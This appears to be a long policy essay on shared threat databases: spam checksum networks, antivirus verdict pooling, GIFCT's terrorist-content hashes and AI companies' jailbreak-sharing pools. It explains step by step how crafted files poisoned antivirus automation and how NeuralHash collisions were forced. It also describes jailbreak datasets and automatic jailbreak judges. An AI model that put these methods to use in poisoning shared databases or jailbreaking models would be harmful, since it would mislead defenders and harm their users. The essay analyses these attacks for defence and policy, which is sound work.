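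Somebody who already has a message needs only one query to check whether it has reached outside mail systems. An employer could do this with a confidential memo.

DCC's designers put recipients' privacy first and the privacy of people who send non-bulk mail second, because they considered receiving mail more private than sending it. They limited guessing in several ways. Servers don't pass on counts below 10, so Anna's colleague has to query the same server that Anna's mail system uses. An organisation with its own server can refuse to answer strangers. Under the rules in the Distributed Checksum Clearinghouse manual, a member's software also neither reports nor asks about mail from a whitelisted sender. If Anna's mail system has whitelisted the payroll company, no fingerprint of the letter leaves it. But a whitelist protects only mail from senders that somebody thought to list in advance,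 and a small office on a public server shares that server with every anonymous user.

Cloudmark's SpamNet, a commercial product based on Razor, received the whole message whenever a user reported one as spam, according to Damiani and colleagues. A user who clicked the wrong button could therefore send Cloudmark a confidential email.

Better hashing can't remove this risk entirely, because recognising a known message and confirming a guess are the same operation. The random bit flips in BinaryShield, Microsoft's fingerprint for attack prompts, make a match less certain, but a fingerprint that can still match a similar prompt can also match a good guess.

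### Peer-to-peer designs

In 2004 Damiani and colleagues proposed a peer-to-peer network in which mail servers would share spam reports without a central operator. Users report spam to their own mail server. When enough users report similar messages, the server sends a signed report, without their names, to several servers that act as collectors. A server that has received many similar messages can ask the collectors whether anyone has reported them. The collectors pass the question to one another and return every report unaltered.

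The server that sent the query then multiplies the confidence stated in each report by the reputation it has given the reporting server, and adds up the results. If three servers report a message with full confidence and have reputations of 0.9, 0.5 and 0, the total is 1.4. A spammer's new mail server has no reputation, so its reports usually add nothing to the total. A dishonest collector can't forge reports, because each has a signature. It could hold some back, but every server uses several collectors and can compare their answers.

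A server sends a query only after the number of similar copies of a message reaches a threshold, so a message that arrives only once doesn't trigger a query. Each server sets its own threshold, which makes it hard for a spammer to stay just below it everywhere. But every query carries the server's signature and goes to all the collectors, so they can all see which server received the mailing.

The design also allows free-riding to protect privacy. A server with only a handful of users may query the network without reporting anything, because leaving out users' names would protect them poorly. Damiani and colleagues published the protocol without a trial, so it is unclear how many servers would have done this.

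In *ALPACAS*, Zhong, Ramaswamy and Li (2008) designed a network that would also hide most of the question. Its software moves a short window along the message one character at a time, hashing the text at each position. It keeps a fixed number of the smallest hashes, 50 in the main privacy tests. Similar messages share most of their windows and therefore most of these hashes. In one pair of real mortgage advertisements, which differed in a few words and their links, eight of ten hashes matched, but none of their DCC or Razor fingerprints did.

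The members divide the range of possible numbers among themselves. To check a message, a member sends one or a few of its numbers to the members responsible for them. If a number belongs to known spam, the reply contains the complete set of numbers for that spam. If it belongs to a legitimate message, the reply contains only a small random part of the set. The rule relies on the fact that people mind disclosing their private mail but not their spam. The member that asked then compares the replies with its own message:

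```
score = (1 + largest overlap with spam − largest overlap with legitimate mail) / 2
```

An overlap of 1 means two sets are identical. A message that overlaps 0.8 with known spam and 0.1 with legitimate mail scores 0.85, above the threshold of about 0.5 that worked best.

The team tested ALPACAS on public collections of email, divided among 67 recipients, and compared it with Bogofilter, a filter that scores the words in a message. When they added innocent words equal to about 80% of each spam message's length, Bogofilter missed nearly all the spam and ALPACAS missed about 7%. When they misspelled every typical spam word, Bogofilter missed 27% and ALPACAS missed 3%. *Privacy-Aware Collaborative Spam Filtering* (Li, Zhong and Ramaswamy, 2009) reported a tenfold improvement over Bogofilter against one kind of attack that was recent at the time. DCC did much worse than either filter, but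 this was a poor test of it because DCC works by counting copies of a message, and 67 mailboxes contain few copies to count.

Li and colleagues also described privacy breaches as extremely rare. The team measured how often a member who received a query could pick out the message behind it from the legitimate mail that member had received. Over all queries, this happened at most 0.17% of the time when a query contained one number. But the rate was at most 0.33% even when a query contained all 50, because the member had usually never received the message. The benefit of sending less appears only in cases where the member did hold a matching message:

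| Numbers sent, out of 50 | Correct guesses when the member held a match |
|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.6–1% |
| 2 | 8–15% |
| 10 | 29–52% |
| 50 | 100% |

The ranges cover networks of 100 to 600 members. One number protects a message well, but a second weakens the protection considerably. The design also assumes that members don't compare the numbers they receive, which could let them learn more than any of them could alone.

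The experiment did not cover someone like Anna's colleague, who writes out guesses instead of searching old mail. ALPACAS's short windows could make guessing easier. They worked best at 8 to 10 characters, so an attacker could test a short phrase, such as a sum of money, without guessing the rest of the letter. The team proposed shuffling the characters in a fixed pattern before hashing them, but left a full study of the protection for later. More shuffling also made the filter less accurate.

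ALPACAS's error rates hardly changed even when 80% of its members stopped answering, because several members held information about the same spam. Members who deliberately gave wrong answers did more harm and caused legitimate mail to be blocked. Fan's 2010 thesis from the same university, *A Study of Attacks on Collaborative Spam Filter*, also concluded that false collaborators could damage such systems. ALPACAS was a proof of concept, and the privacy problem remained. *Spamdoop*, a later paper by AlMahmoud, Damiani and colleagues, still described the disclosure of email content as a well-known problem of collaborative spam detection.

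### What became of the networks

The best-documented setback for DCC was a change to its licence. *DCC no longer open source* (jmason.ie, March 2005), a post on a SpamAssassin developer's blog, reported a new clause that excluded sellers of filtering and networks that gave no data back. The change appeared to be part of an agreement with Commtouch, which owned a patent on sharing hashes of spam. SpamAssassin's developers wanted anyone who could use SpamAssassin to be able to use everything in its default configuration, so they planned to switch DCC off by default, as they had already done with Razor.

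The clause that discouraged free-riding also made the Distributed Checksum Clearinghouse (DCC) harder to adopt. DCC's 2008 licence no longer mentions the patent, but it keeps the exclusions and no longer lets people distribute modified versions under the DCC name. SpamAssassin still leaves DCC off by default and gives the licence restrictions as a reason. Administrators who want DCC have to install it separately and then enable it. Hamilton predicted in 1998 that fewer people would use a system that needed a separate installation, but there are no figures for how many sites DCC lost this way.

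The outdated Linux packages from 2005 searched for the fastest server so aggressively that they could set off the defences against denial-of-service attacks, and DCC's operators often had to block the systems that used them. Some distributors had also broken the script that would have installed a newer version. The licence change may explain why the packages stopped at 2005, but the dates alone don't prove it.

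Razor's future depended on Cloudmark, which the email security company Proofpoint bought in 2017. It is unclear whether the volunteer network still operates.

Meanwhile, the largest mail providers had plenty of reports from their own users. Attenberg, Weinberger and colleagues (2009) explained in *Collaborative spam filtering with the hashing trick* that services such as Yahoo! Mail and Gmail trained their filters on messages that users had marked as spam or legitimate. Most users marked very few messages, but these providers had many users.

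Such a provider has less need for a shared network. If it hosts a fifth of the addresses on a spammer's list of a million, it receives 200,000 copies and can detect the repetition on its own. It can also compare the full messages without showing fingerprints to outsiders. This probably drew some of the most useful potential members away from the shared networks, though this is inferred from the providers' size and not documented. An AI company with a very large share of users might likewise learn less from a jailbreak pool than its smaller competitors would, except about jailbreaks that appear only once.

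Mutation attacks are another plausible cause of decline. The two mortgage advertisements show that slightly altered spam could escape both DCC and Razor, but one pair isn't enough to tell how often this happened.

DCC is still running. Rhyolite Software's *Distributed Checksum Clearinghouses Source* lists program files that the company updated in March 2024. The company's *Distributed Checksum Clearinghouse Graphs*, a status page generated on 5 August 2026, describes a global network of about 200 servers. The script that produces the page dates from 2016, so that number may be out of date.

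## 2009 to 2021: rival companies pool malware verdicts and image hashes

Members of a spam network seldom had anything to gain by harming one another, but antivirus companies might, because they sell competing products. They have still long exchanged samples of malicious software (malware) and their verdicts on it. Social media platforms similarly share fingerprints of terrorist images and videos. Both arrangements are closer to a jailbreak pool than DCC or Razor are, because the members are firms that know each other's names.

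### Kaspersky's harmless files

Much of the antivirus companies' exchange goes through VirusTotal, a service launched in 2004 and now owned by Google. Anyone can upload a suspicious file and see which companies' scanners flag it. The companies receive the uploaded files and can get each other's verdicts. If ten rivals call a file a Trojan, a company knows where to begin its own analysis, but it could also skip the analysis and copy the verdict.

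In 2009 a German computer magazine tested whether antivirus companies copied each other's detections. It made a harmless file, asked the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky Lab to add a false detection for it, and uploaded it to VirusTotal. Some months later more than 20 scanners flagged the file, according to *On the way to better testing*, a post on Kaspersky's research blog, Securelist. Kaspersky then ran a larger test with 20 harmless files. It added false detections for ten of them and uploaded all 20 repeatedly over several days. After ten days other companies were flagging all ten files with false detections, and up to 14 companies flagged the same file. Kaspersky presented the result to journalists in Moscow in January 2010 and gave them the files so they could check it.

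Fourteen was the maximum, and WeLiveSecurity's *Kaspersky Virus Total and unacceptable shortcuts* (2010), on rival company ESET's blog, pointed out that several companies had flagged only one or two of the files. Kaspersky accepted that some detections probably came from aggressive heuristics (general rules for spotting unfamiliar malware) rather than copying. The ten files without a false detection could have shown how often that happens, but Kaspersky's account gives no result for them.

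Kaspersky blamed the way magazines tested antivirus products. A tester might scan hundreds of thousands of files, have time to examine only some, and judge the rest partly by how many scanners flagged them. A company that correctly left a harmless file alone could then lose marks because its rivals had wrongly flagged it. Razor's reputation system for reporters also rewarded agreement, but antivirus companies' sales depended on it.

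A false verdict can spread even if nobody plants it. Boris Sharov, chief executive of Kaspersky's Russian competitor Dr.Web, told KrebsOnSecurity (2015) that his company had sent a testing laboratory slightly modified clean files and said openly that they were clean. Seven products flagged them, and a week later half of the products did, although Dr.Web had never flagged them.

A scanner's verdict adds little evidence if it was copied from another scanner. Suppose each scanner wrongly flags one clean file in 100, and a company blocks a file when three particular scanners agree. If the scanners make their mistakes independently, all three will flag one clean file in a million. If two of them copy the third, all three will flag one in 100, though the company still sees three verdicts.

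Sharing verdicts would have little point if every company checked every file for itself. Kurt Wismer, a reader who commented on the KrebsOnSecurity article, argued that companies which really worked together would divide the labour, and that samples from a competent rival were the least likely to be wrong. Another reader put the number of new samples at over 100,000 a day, too many for any one company to analyse. Sharov described a check that takes less work, which is to test incoming samples against a large collection of files known to be clean. It catches mistakes only about files in the collection, and he acknowledged that nobody could collect every clean file.

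### Crafted files and an accusation of sabotage

On 6 March 2013 somebody attacked Microsoft's automated antivirus systems. The next day the company's antivirus software began to flag a Brother printer installer, an Epson program and a small file utility as malware. *Working together to defeat attacks against AV automation* (Jia and Batchelder, 2013) reported that Microsoft corrected the mistake within eight hours, but that it had already affected hundreds of thousands of customers.

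The two Microsoft researchers explained the method in a set of conference slides, Batchelder and Jia (2013), in *Immunity from antimalware automation attacks*:

1. The attacker took a harmless program and inserted fragments of the patterns that antivirus products use to recognise malware. The fragments went into the part of the file that holds resources such as icons, so the program's own code stayed the same.
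2. The attacker uploaded the file to VirusTotal through Tor, a network that hides where a connection comes from. Many companies wrote detections for the file and passed it on to others.
3. Microsoft's system took the file for disguised malware and automatically wrote a detection pattern for it.
4. Part of that pattern came from the harmless code, so it also matched the genuine program on customers' computers.

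The attacker submitted about 300 files of this kind by 12 April. About 2,000 junk files followed from the end of that month, apparently to find collisions, meaning different files with the same fingerprint. Microsoft was using a short checksum in some of its detection patterns, and one junk file nearly caused another false detection. Batchelder and Jia worried that an attacker could alter real malware until its checksum matched a chosen company's harmless program. If an antivirus company then correctly flagged the malware, it would also block the harmless program.

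Two of the crafted files reached the August test set of AV-Test, a firm that evaluates antivirus products. Antivirus companies had given the files to sample-collection services, which passed them to testers, who trusted those companies. Products could then have earned marks for detecting harmless files.

The attacks also targeted antivirus companies other than Microsoft. AVG's former technology chief told Reuters that bad samples had arrived in waves, usually four times a year, for about four years. Kaspersky said somebody had tricked its software in November 2012 into flagging files from the Chinese company Tencent, the Russian company Mail.ru and the games platform Steam. Antivirus companies met privately in Berlin in October 2013 to discuss the attacks, but nobody publicly identified the culprit.

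In August 2015 Reuters reported that two anonymous former employees of Kaspersky Lab had accused the company of trying for more than ten years to make rivals flag harmless files, most actively between 2009 and 2013. They said its engineers had studied competitors' software, put bad code into important files found on many PCs, and sent these to VirusTotal anonymously. They also said co-founder Eugene Kaspersky ordered some of the attacks, partly because he thought smaller rivals were stealing his company's work. Microsoft was allegedly a target because many smaller companies followed its verdicts.

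Kaspersky Lab (2015) called the allegations "meritless and simply false". It said it had carried out only the 2010 experiment, with 20 useless files that could not have caused false positives on anyone's computer, and had published the result.

Two weeks after the first article, Reuters described emails in which Eugene Kaspersky discussed "rubbing out" AVG. In one, from October 2009, he called this a method "which we will DEFINITELY use". Former employees said he meant tricking AVG's software into false positives. He also wrote of an earlier success against an unnamed competitor in China. A Chinese expert told Reuters that Kaspersky had faked some detections there so that Jiangmin, which copied them, would cause trouble on its own customers' computers. Kaspersky replied that the emails might not be legitimate.

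The emails don't confirm that an attack on AVG took place, and Reuters had no evidence linking Kaspersky to Microsoft's printer incident. Sharov, who had no commercial reason to defend Kaspersky, doubted that it had deliberately attacked another company. The attacks are much better documented than the accusation against Kaspersky. Batchelder told his staff not to look for the attacker, because the companies had built their systems on trust and would remain vulnerable whoever it was.

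Microsoft therefore changed how it handled other companies' samples and verdicts. Its sharing rules began to require each sample's source, and its automated systems stopped giving files "credit" for being detected by other products. It also screened for crafted files and replaced the weak checksum with a cryptographic hash. By 2015, security executives told Reuters that false positives were much less of a problem, partly because companies had become less willing to accept a rival's verdict without question.

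A jailbreak pool could likewise require members to state where each prompt came from. A prompt that a member's own staff saw a customer use deserves more trust than one that was uploaded anonymously and passed through three companies.

### VirusTotal's contribution rule

The companies that copied verdicts were also free-riding, and in May 2016 VirusTotal acted against those that gave nothing back. VirusTotal's *Maintaining a healthy community* (2016) lets a scanner company receive other scanners' verdicts through the automated service only if it adds its own scanner to the public site. New scanners also need a certificate or a review from independent testers. DCC's licence had excluded networks that returned no data, but VirusTotal could enforce its rule by switching off a feed. In the same announcement, VirusTotal reminded antivirus companies not to copy each other's detections without checking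 them.

Established companies had pushed for the change. Trend Micro's technology chief, Raimund Genes, complained in The Register's *Infosec freeloaders not welcome as malware silo VirusTotal gets tough* (2016) that some newcomers advertised their products as needing no patterns of known malware while relying on patterns from VirusTotal, "contributed by those very companies they're competing against". Reuters' *Software security suffers as upstarts lose access to virus data* (2016) reported that some companies relied on the database completely and withheld their own analysis for fear that others would discover this. Other newcomers said they withheld their verdicts for competitive reasons.

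The companies that stood to lose access reacted differently:

| Company | Response to the rule |
|---|---|
| Cylance | Gave up the verdicts two weeks earlier because it did not want to share its technology |
| Palo Alto Networks | Said it did not rely on other companies' verdicts and would still receive the files |
| SentinelOne | Said VirusTotal had cut it off against its will, and bought another feed |
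| CrowdStrike | Negotiated, and added its machine-learning scanner in August 2016 |

The most substantial objection came from SentinelOne, whose software watched what programs did as they ran, while VirusTotal expected a scanner that could inspect a file without running it. SentinelOne said it had offered to connect the two systems and that VirusTotal had not answered at first. It also speculated, without proof, that older competitors might have organised the change. A rule that requires one kind of contribution can exclude a member that is willing to offer another.

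SentinelOne also said that losing VirusTotal hardly mattered because it was only one of seven outside sources the company used. Andreas Marx of AV-Test expected detection rates to fall among the newcomers in general. Cylance's research chief, whose company competed with them, went further and said that many of the newer products were "simply not functioning right now". Nobody seems to have published measurements that would show whether losing VirusTotal hurt detection.

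By late August the rule had brought in CrowdStrike, and people familiar with the matter expected two more companies to join within weeks (Menn, 2016, *CrowdStrike, other cybersecurity firms integrating industry cooperative*). SentinelOne and Cylance still had not joined. Companies that lost access to the verdicts could still get the malware files. VirusTotal kept the rule's principle when it changed its prices in October 2025. Contributors can get a free feed of "blindspots", presumably malware that their own scanners miss, while the access tiers exclude security companies that contribute no detections (VirusTotal, 2025).

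The rule requires a working scanner rather than a number of reports. A member of a jailbreak pool could meet a quota of reports with old or trivial jailbreaks. A classifier that gives a verdict on every entry would be harder to fake, and the other members would soon notice if it was useless. But the classifier would have to stay inside the pool. Otherwise attackers could test jailbreaks against it, as the 2013 attacker used VirusTotal's openness to find out which files the scanners would flag.

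### Fingerprints for pictures

A perceptual hash is a fuzzy fingerprint for pictures, which should stay nearly the same when somebody resizes a picture or saves it in another format. In one simple kind, software shrinks the picture to a small grid of grey squares and moves along each row, writing 1 if the next square is brighter and 0 if it isn't. Here is an invented row before and after somebody brightens the picture:

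```
             brightness of squares      fingerprint
original     52   60   58   71   90     1 0 1 1
brightened   72   80   78   91  110     1 0 1 1
```

The fingerprint is the same even though all five numbers have changed. But cropping the picture or adding a border moves the squares and can change many bits at once. GIFCT's *Advances in Hashing for Counterterrorism* notes that perceptual hashes usually take more computing power to produce, store and use than cryptographic ones, and recommends combining types.

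The best-known perceptual hash is PhotoDNA, which Microsoft developed with the computer scientist Hany Farid to find known images of child sexual abuse. It converts a picture to greyscale, resizes it to a standard size, divides it into a grid and records how the brightness changes within each square. Software then measures the distance between two fingerprints and, as with Nilsimsa, applies a threshold to decide whether the pictures match.

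### GIFCT's shared database

The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) is a non-profit that four technology companies founded in 2017. It runs a database of hashes, or fingerprints, of terrorist and violent extremist material. By the end of 2025 it had 39 members, including Anthropic, one of seven that joined that year, according to GIFCT's *Our Impact in 2025* (2026). Anthropic is not on GIFCT's list of 23 companies and services that use the database or are connecting to it.

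According to GIFCT's *2025 Annual and Transparency Report* (2026), only GIFCT and members that have signed an information-sharing agreement can access its hash database. When a member finds a terrorist video on its platform that meets GIFCT's criteria, it computes a fingerprint of the video and adds it to the database with a label. The criteria at first covered only images and videos from groups on a United Nations sanctions list for Al-Qaida and ISIL. In 2019 GIFCT added footage that attackers film of their own violence, and later added manifestos and branded propaganda.

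Adding a fingerprint to the GIFCT database doesn't automatically remove anything from another member's platform. When another member's software finds a match, that member decides what to do under its own rules, as recipients do in DCC. In GIFCT's example, a company sends the match to a human reviewer. But the members that add entries have to decide what counts as terrorist material. GIFCT tries to limit disagreement by restricting the database to severe cases on which its members broadly agree.

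At the end of 2025 the database held about 2.4 million fingerprints of about 408,000 distinct items, or almost six per item: 329,000 images, 79,000 videos and 200 texts. The number of fingerprints grew by about 123,500 during the year, but the database had also held about 408,000 distinct items a year earlier (GIFCT, 2025). New items may have replaced deleted ones, or most of the additions may have been further fingerprints of material the database already covered, as one would expect if people kept altering that material.

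Members can record whether they agree with an entry, but only about 2% of the fingerprints have any such feedback. Most of it is favourable, but it is weak evidence about the other 98%, more than 2.3 million fingerprints, on which no second company has recorded an opinion. A Razor-style score for each contributor would therefore be based on very little data. A jailbreak pool could have the same problem if its members used entries but never reported back.

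### Copies of the Christchurch video

On 15 March 2019 a man attacked two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast the attack live. People reposted many altered versions of the video, some cropped and some filmed from a screen. At the end of 2025, 90,772 fingerprints in GIFCT's database carried the Christchurch label, almost 4% of the total.

This total counts fingerprints rather than altered copies, and one copy can have several fingerprints, while one fuzzy fingerprint can cover many copies. If the Christchurch material had six fingerprints per item, like the rest of the database, the total would represent about 15,000 distinct items, but GIFCT doesn't publish the ratio for individual attacks.

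The number of fingerprints under the labels for other attacks varies enormously. A 2022 killing in Udaipur, India, has 119,764, while a livestreamed 2023 attack at a bank in Louisville, Kentucky, has three. Much of the difference is probably due to how far each video spread and how many members chose to fingerprint it. One event can require tens of thousands of entries, even when members use fingerprints designed to survive alteration.

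### Forced collisions in NeuralHash

In August 2021 Apple announced that iPhones would check photos being uploaded to iCloud against fingerprints of known child sexual abuse images. NeuralHash, a neural network already present in Apple's operating systems, produced the fingerprints. Within weeks programmers had extracted and published the network, and others used it to make pairs of unrelated pictures with identical fingerprints.

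The method resembles the aimed additions that defeated Nilsimsa, but it creates a match instead of avoiding one. The attacker starts with a harmless picture and a fingerprint to imitate. Software uses the published network to calculate which small pixel changes would bring the picture's fingerprint closer to the target, makes them, and repeats this until the fingerprints match.

Such a picture could get an innocent person flagged. Apple planned to have people review flagged pictures before reporting anyone, and a reviewer would see at once that this one was harmless. Many people opposed the image-matching plan, mainly over privacy, and Apple later abandoned it.

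A shared database faces a worse version of this attack, which Batchelder and Jia had feared for malware. An attacker could alter a real terrorist image until its fingerprint matched that of a news photograph. A moderator who looked at the altered image would correctly add it to the database, and members' systems would then flag the photograph. As with the attacks on SpamBayes, reporter scores would not help. The remaining defence is for each member to look at its matches before removing them.

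### Who can check the entries

Outsiders can't see what the fingerprints in GIFCT's database represent. Just Security's *GIFCT possibly the most important acronym you've never heard of* objected that neither regulators nor researchers could audit the material, even though 72% of the entries fell under "glorification of terrorist acts", one of the vaguest labels. At the end of 2025, that label covered about 76% of the entries that had a behaviour label.

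EFF, an American digital rights group, cited an estimate that YouTube was removing about 20% of videos documenting human rights violations in Syria, up from about 13% before the pandemic. In EFF's example, if YouTube's software mistook one of these videos for terrorist material and the company shared its fingerprint, several platforms might delete the evidence. The Knight First Amendment Institute published an essay raising the concern that a government could also use such a database to suppress its opponents, because adding an image makes it easier to remove from many services.

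GIFCT answers that each member decides for itself what to do about a match. That works for a company with enough moderators, but Global Network Initiative's *Hash Databases, Due Diligence, and the Boundaries of Government Oversight* points out that smaller platforms have less capacity to review what a match refers to. Those platforms may also be the members most tempted to trust the database.

GIFCT says it can't provide access to the original material because it stores only fingerprints. The companies have argued that European privacy law prevents them from keeping a shared collection of the originals, and Just Security wanted legislators to correct this. Each company also deletes its own copy of an original when its retention period ends. It may then remove the fingerprint, because nobody can check it any more. If it keeps the fingerprint, other members can still match against an entry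 that its contributor can no longer verify.

GIFCT has allowed some outside scrutiny. GIFCT (2021) reported that it had commissioned a human rights assessment on the advice of civil society groups. It later began to sample and review entries for quality. In 2024 researchers from START, an American consortium that studies terrorism, led a review of the database with member companies and experts from six government and civil society organisations. In its *Hash-Sharing Database Review*, GIFCT promised to carry out the recommendations during 2025. These reviews cover GIFCT's criteria and procedures, but they don't give outsiders a way to look up a particular entry and challenge it.

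The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that fingerprints child sexual abuse images, checks its entries before it shares them. Its assessors view and grade every image its analysts find, and a separate team reviews their assessments, according to IWF's *All-time hash data*. This costs much more than letting members add what they like, but it means somebody other than the contributor has seen the original image.

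The consultancy BSR warned Lantern, a different sharing programme, that publishing details could help malicious people manipulate the system and expose companies to legal scrutiny, which would discourage them from taking part. BSR suggested showing some information to a select group and publishing the rest. The case for limiting access is even stronger for a jailbreak pool that holds full prompts, but a few outside auditors could still read a random sample of entries and report how many they would have labelled differently.

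## 2023 to 2026: jailbreak collections and the terms on which companies share them

Anyone can download hundreds of thousands of jailbreaks. A closed pool is therefore worth its risks only if it offers companies something the public collections lack, such as recent jailbreaks that still work.

### Public collections

JailbreakChat, one of the first jailbreak pools, was a website run by hobbyists that opened in early 2023. People submitted prompts, and the site published them after a brief check. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) explains that users then voted for prompts that worked and against those that failed. The system was like Razor without the trust scores. Users could change their votes when a prompt stopped working, but only if they tried it again.

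In *Do Anything Now* (2023), Shen, Chen and colleagues combined the site's 79 prompts with others from Reddit, the chat service Discord, two more websites and two existing datasets. They collected 15,140 prompts from December 2022 to December 2023 and counted 1,405, about 9%, as jailbreaks. The platforms' users supplied most of the labels. On the website FlowGPT, for example, the team counted every prompt tagged "jailbreak" as one.

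To check the labels, three people independently classified 200 of the jailbreaks and 200 ordinary prompts. Their agreement was 0.925 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. This figure doesn't measure how often the users' tags were wrong.

A few accounts posted many of the jailbreaks. Of the 803 accounts that posted any, 79% did so only once. Another 28 kept refining jailbreaks for more than 100 days and posted about nine each, or roughly 250 in total.

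A popular prompt may still fail on a particular model, so *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) stores each prompt with the target model, the harmful goal, the model's response, the number of queries and a verdict on whether the jailbreak succeeded. A company pool could use much the same format.

The prompts in JailbreakBench try to elicit help with 100 harmful tasks, each paired with a harmless request on the same topic. For example, one task is to plan a fake charity, and its harmless counterpart is to describe businesses that misused donations. A defence that blocks both is probably reacting to the topic rather than the harm.

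Chao and colleagues also compared six automatic judges with the majority view of three experts. The best, a Llama 3 model with custom instructions, agreed with the experts on 90.7% of 300 examples, but it wrongly counted 11.6% of the negative examples as successful jailbreaks. A judge that only matched set phrases agreed with them 56% of the time. The experts agreed with each other about 95% of the time.

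Later collections are much larger:

| Collection | Size | Source | What the labels record |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | 1,405 jailbreaks | Online communities, websites and datasets | Mostly whether users called the prompt a jailbreak |
| JailbreakBench | Prompts for 100 harmful tasks | Published attack methods and JailbreakChat | Target model, response, queries and success |
| JailbreakDB | 445,752 jailbreak prompts and 1,094,122 harmless ones | 48 sources of jailbreaks and 14 of harmless prompts | Whether the prompt is a jailbreak attempt, its source and whether it uses an evasion technique |
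| *The Art of the Jailbreak* | 114,000 jailbreaks | 912 strategies applied to 125 starting prompts | How each prompt was made |

*SoK* (Hong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reviews the research on jailbreaks and presents JailbreakDB, a collection of prompts. The collection's "jailbreak" label covers both plain and disguised harmful requests and doesn't show whether a prompt ever worked. A company that wants only disguised requests has to filter on the separate label for evasion techniques.

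A collection's size is a poor guide to how many different attacks it contains. *The Art of the Jailbreak* (2026) has 114,000 entries because it combines each of 912 strategies with each of 125 starting prompts. Hall's spammer produced thousands of advertisements from a few paragraphs in the same way. The combinations are useful for testing a classifier, but a company that has seen all 912 strategies may learn little from another starting prompt.

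Some of the most useful material stays private. The security company Gray Swan runs public competitions in which people attack AI models, and its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* counts 8.5 million attack conversations. Gray Swan keeps its benchmark items private because its scores would be meaningless if developers trained on them.

### The Frontier Model Forum's exchange

The Frontier Model Forum has had a mandate to set up information sharing since its launch in July 2023, but its members signed an agreement only in March 2025. While they negotiated, the Forum helped notify researchers at other member companies about jailbreak techniques that Anthropic was publishing. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three categories of information that members may share:

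- Vulnerabilities are flaws that compromise a model's safety, security or intended function. Jailbreaks and data poisoning belong here.
- Threats are attempts to manipulate a model or gain unauthorised access to it. Members can share information about the people responsible and their methods.
- Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to develop a biological weapon.

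The agreement is voluntary. It covers only major risks to national security and public safety, mainly chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and advanced cyberattacks, so it presumably doesn't cover a jailbreak that gets a chatbot to write pornography.

In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had shared "jailbreak repositories" and that the Forum intended to try sharing with non-member companies, starting with other frontier AI developers. Its May brief on information sharing still described this expansion as future work. The Forum's *Publications* list, which runs to the end of July 2026, includes no later document on the exchange.

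In the May brief, the Frontier Model Forum also lists nine permitted uses of the information, all for safety or security. For instance, a company may use a rival's jailbreaks to test its own model or to generate training data that closes a known gap. The list doesn't specify whether a company may sell a classifier it improved this way, which is the question Razor's volunteers raised about Cloudmark.

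The Forum has not said publicly what format the entries take, how many there are, who checks them or how it measures their effect. It says sharing led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms" but gives no example or figure. GIFCT, by contrast, publishes the number of fingerprints in its database and the share that have received feedback. The Forum has good reason to keep the jailbreaks secret, but publishing the number of entries or the median time from report to fix would help an attacker very little.

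Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (6 April 2026) reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the three companies were also sharing information through the Forum to detect "adversarial distillation". This is the training of a model on a stronger model's answers in violation of the terms of service set by the stronger model's owner. The copy can acquire the stronger model's abilities without its safeguards, so the practice is a safety problem as well as a commercial one.

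Companies probably find it easier to share signs that someone is copying their models through distillation than to share jailbreaks. A report of distillation identifies an outsider who is harming all of them, while a jailbreak exposes a weakness in the contributor's own product. If members actively share signs of distillation, that would therefore be weak evidence that they also share their worst jailbreaks.

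### Other channels

Companies also have routes outside the Forum's exchange. In *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (Meserole, 2026), the Forum's director told a US House committee in June that many developers already had voluntary channels to the government, including to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He advised building on these because new institutions would take longer to earn trust. He also wanted channels to favour useful information over volume, so that important reports don't get lost.

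Companies have made more visible progress on grading jailbreaks. Anthropic worked with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners on its draft severity scale from July 2026, according to Quartz (2026). In November the Forum proposed its own rating system. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope, and how easy* (Ferreira, 2026) compared it to CVSS, the standard way of scoring software vulnerabilities. A common scale would help members decide which entries to read first, but it wouldn't oblige anybody to contribute entries.

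Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also planning a safety standards body without government oversight, which they hope to launch by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. It is unclear whether the body would handle jailbreaks.

### Why a company might withhold a jailbreak

A company that shares jailbreaks gives its rivals the results of testing it paid for. It may also reveal how its safeguards work, since a prompt that gets past a classifier shows what the classifier misses. But a disaster involving one company's model could lead to restrictions on every company, so each has some interest in its rivals' safety.

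Competition law adds to the uncertainty. Regulators watch information exchanges between rivals because the companies can use the same meetings to coordinate prices or release dates. The Forum says its legal arrangements ensure compliance with antitrust law, but Meserole asked Congress for clear guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export control rules. He also wanted to know when information that companies volunteer to an agency could become public.

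In June 2026, the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, and Anthropic withdrew the model from the public altogether, according to CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026). The department acted after American officials received reports that researchers at Amazon and several other companies had jailbroken the model, and Anthropic did not immediately fix the problem and disable access. Amazon and Anthropic both belong to the Forum. Any member thinking of reporting a serious flaw in its own model now has to consider what happens if the report reaches the government before the fix is ready.

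A written record creates legal risk even if nobody leaks it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that documenting a model's risks could later help plaintiffs prove negligence. Regulators can demand such records too. The US Federal Trade Commission, for example, can subpoena them when it investigates possible consumer protection violations. A record showing that a company took from March to June to fix a jailbreak would look bad in such an inquiry, while one showing a fix within two days could help its defence.

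The Forum's May brief recommends designing exchanges so that taking part doesn't trigger a duty to report to regulators. This design removes one reason for companies to withhold information, but it also means the government may not hear about a dangerous flaw.

### A payoff example

Even a company with no legal worries might prefer to read other members' entries and keep its own. Suppose six companies each find one serious jailbreak per quarter. Contributing it costs a company 3 units in legal work, embarrassment and help to rivals, and each entry from another member is worth 1 unit to the reader. These numbers are invented, but they show how the rules of access change the decision:

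| Other companies that contribute | Contribute | Withhold, with open access | Withhold, with access tied to contribution |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 | +2 | +5 | 0 |
| 4 | +1 | +4 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | +3 | 0 |
| 1 | −2 | +1 | 0 |
| 0 | −3 | 0 | 0 |

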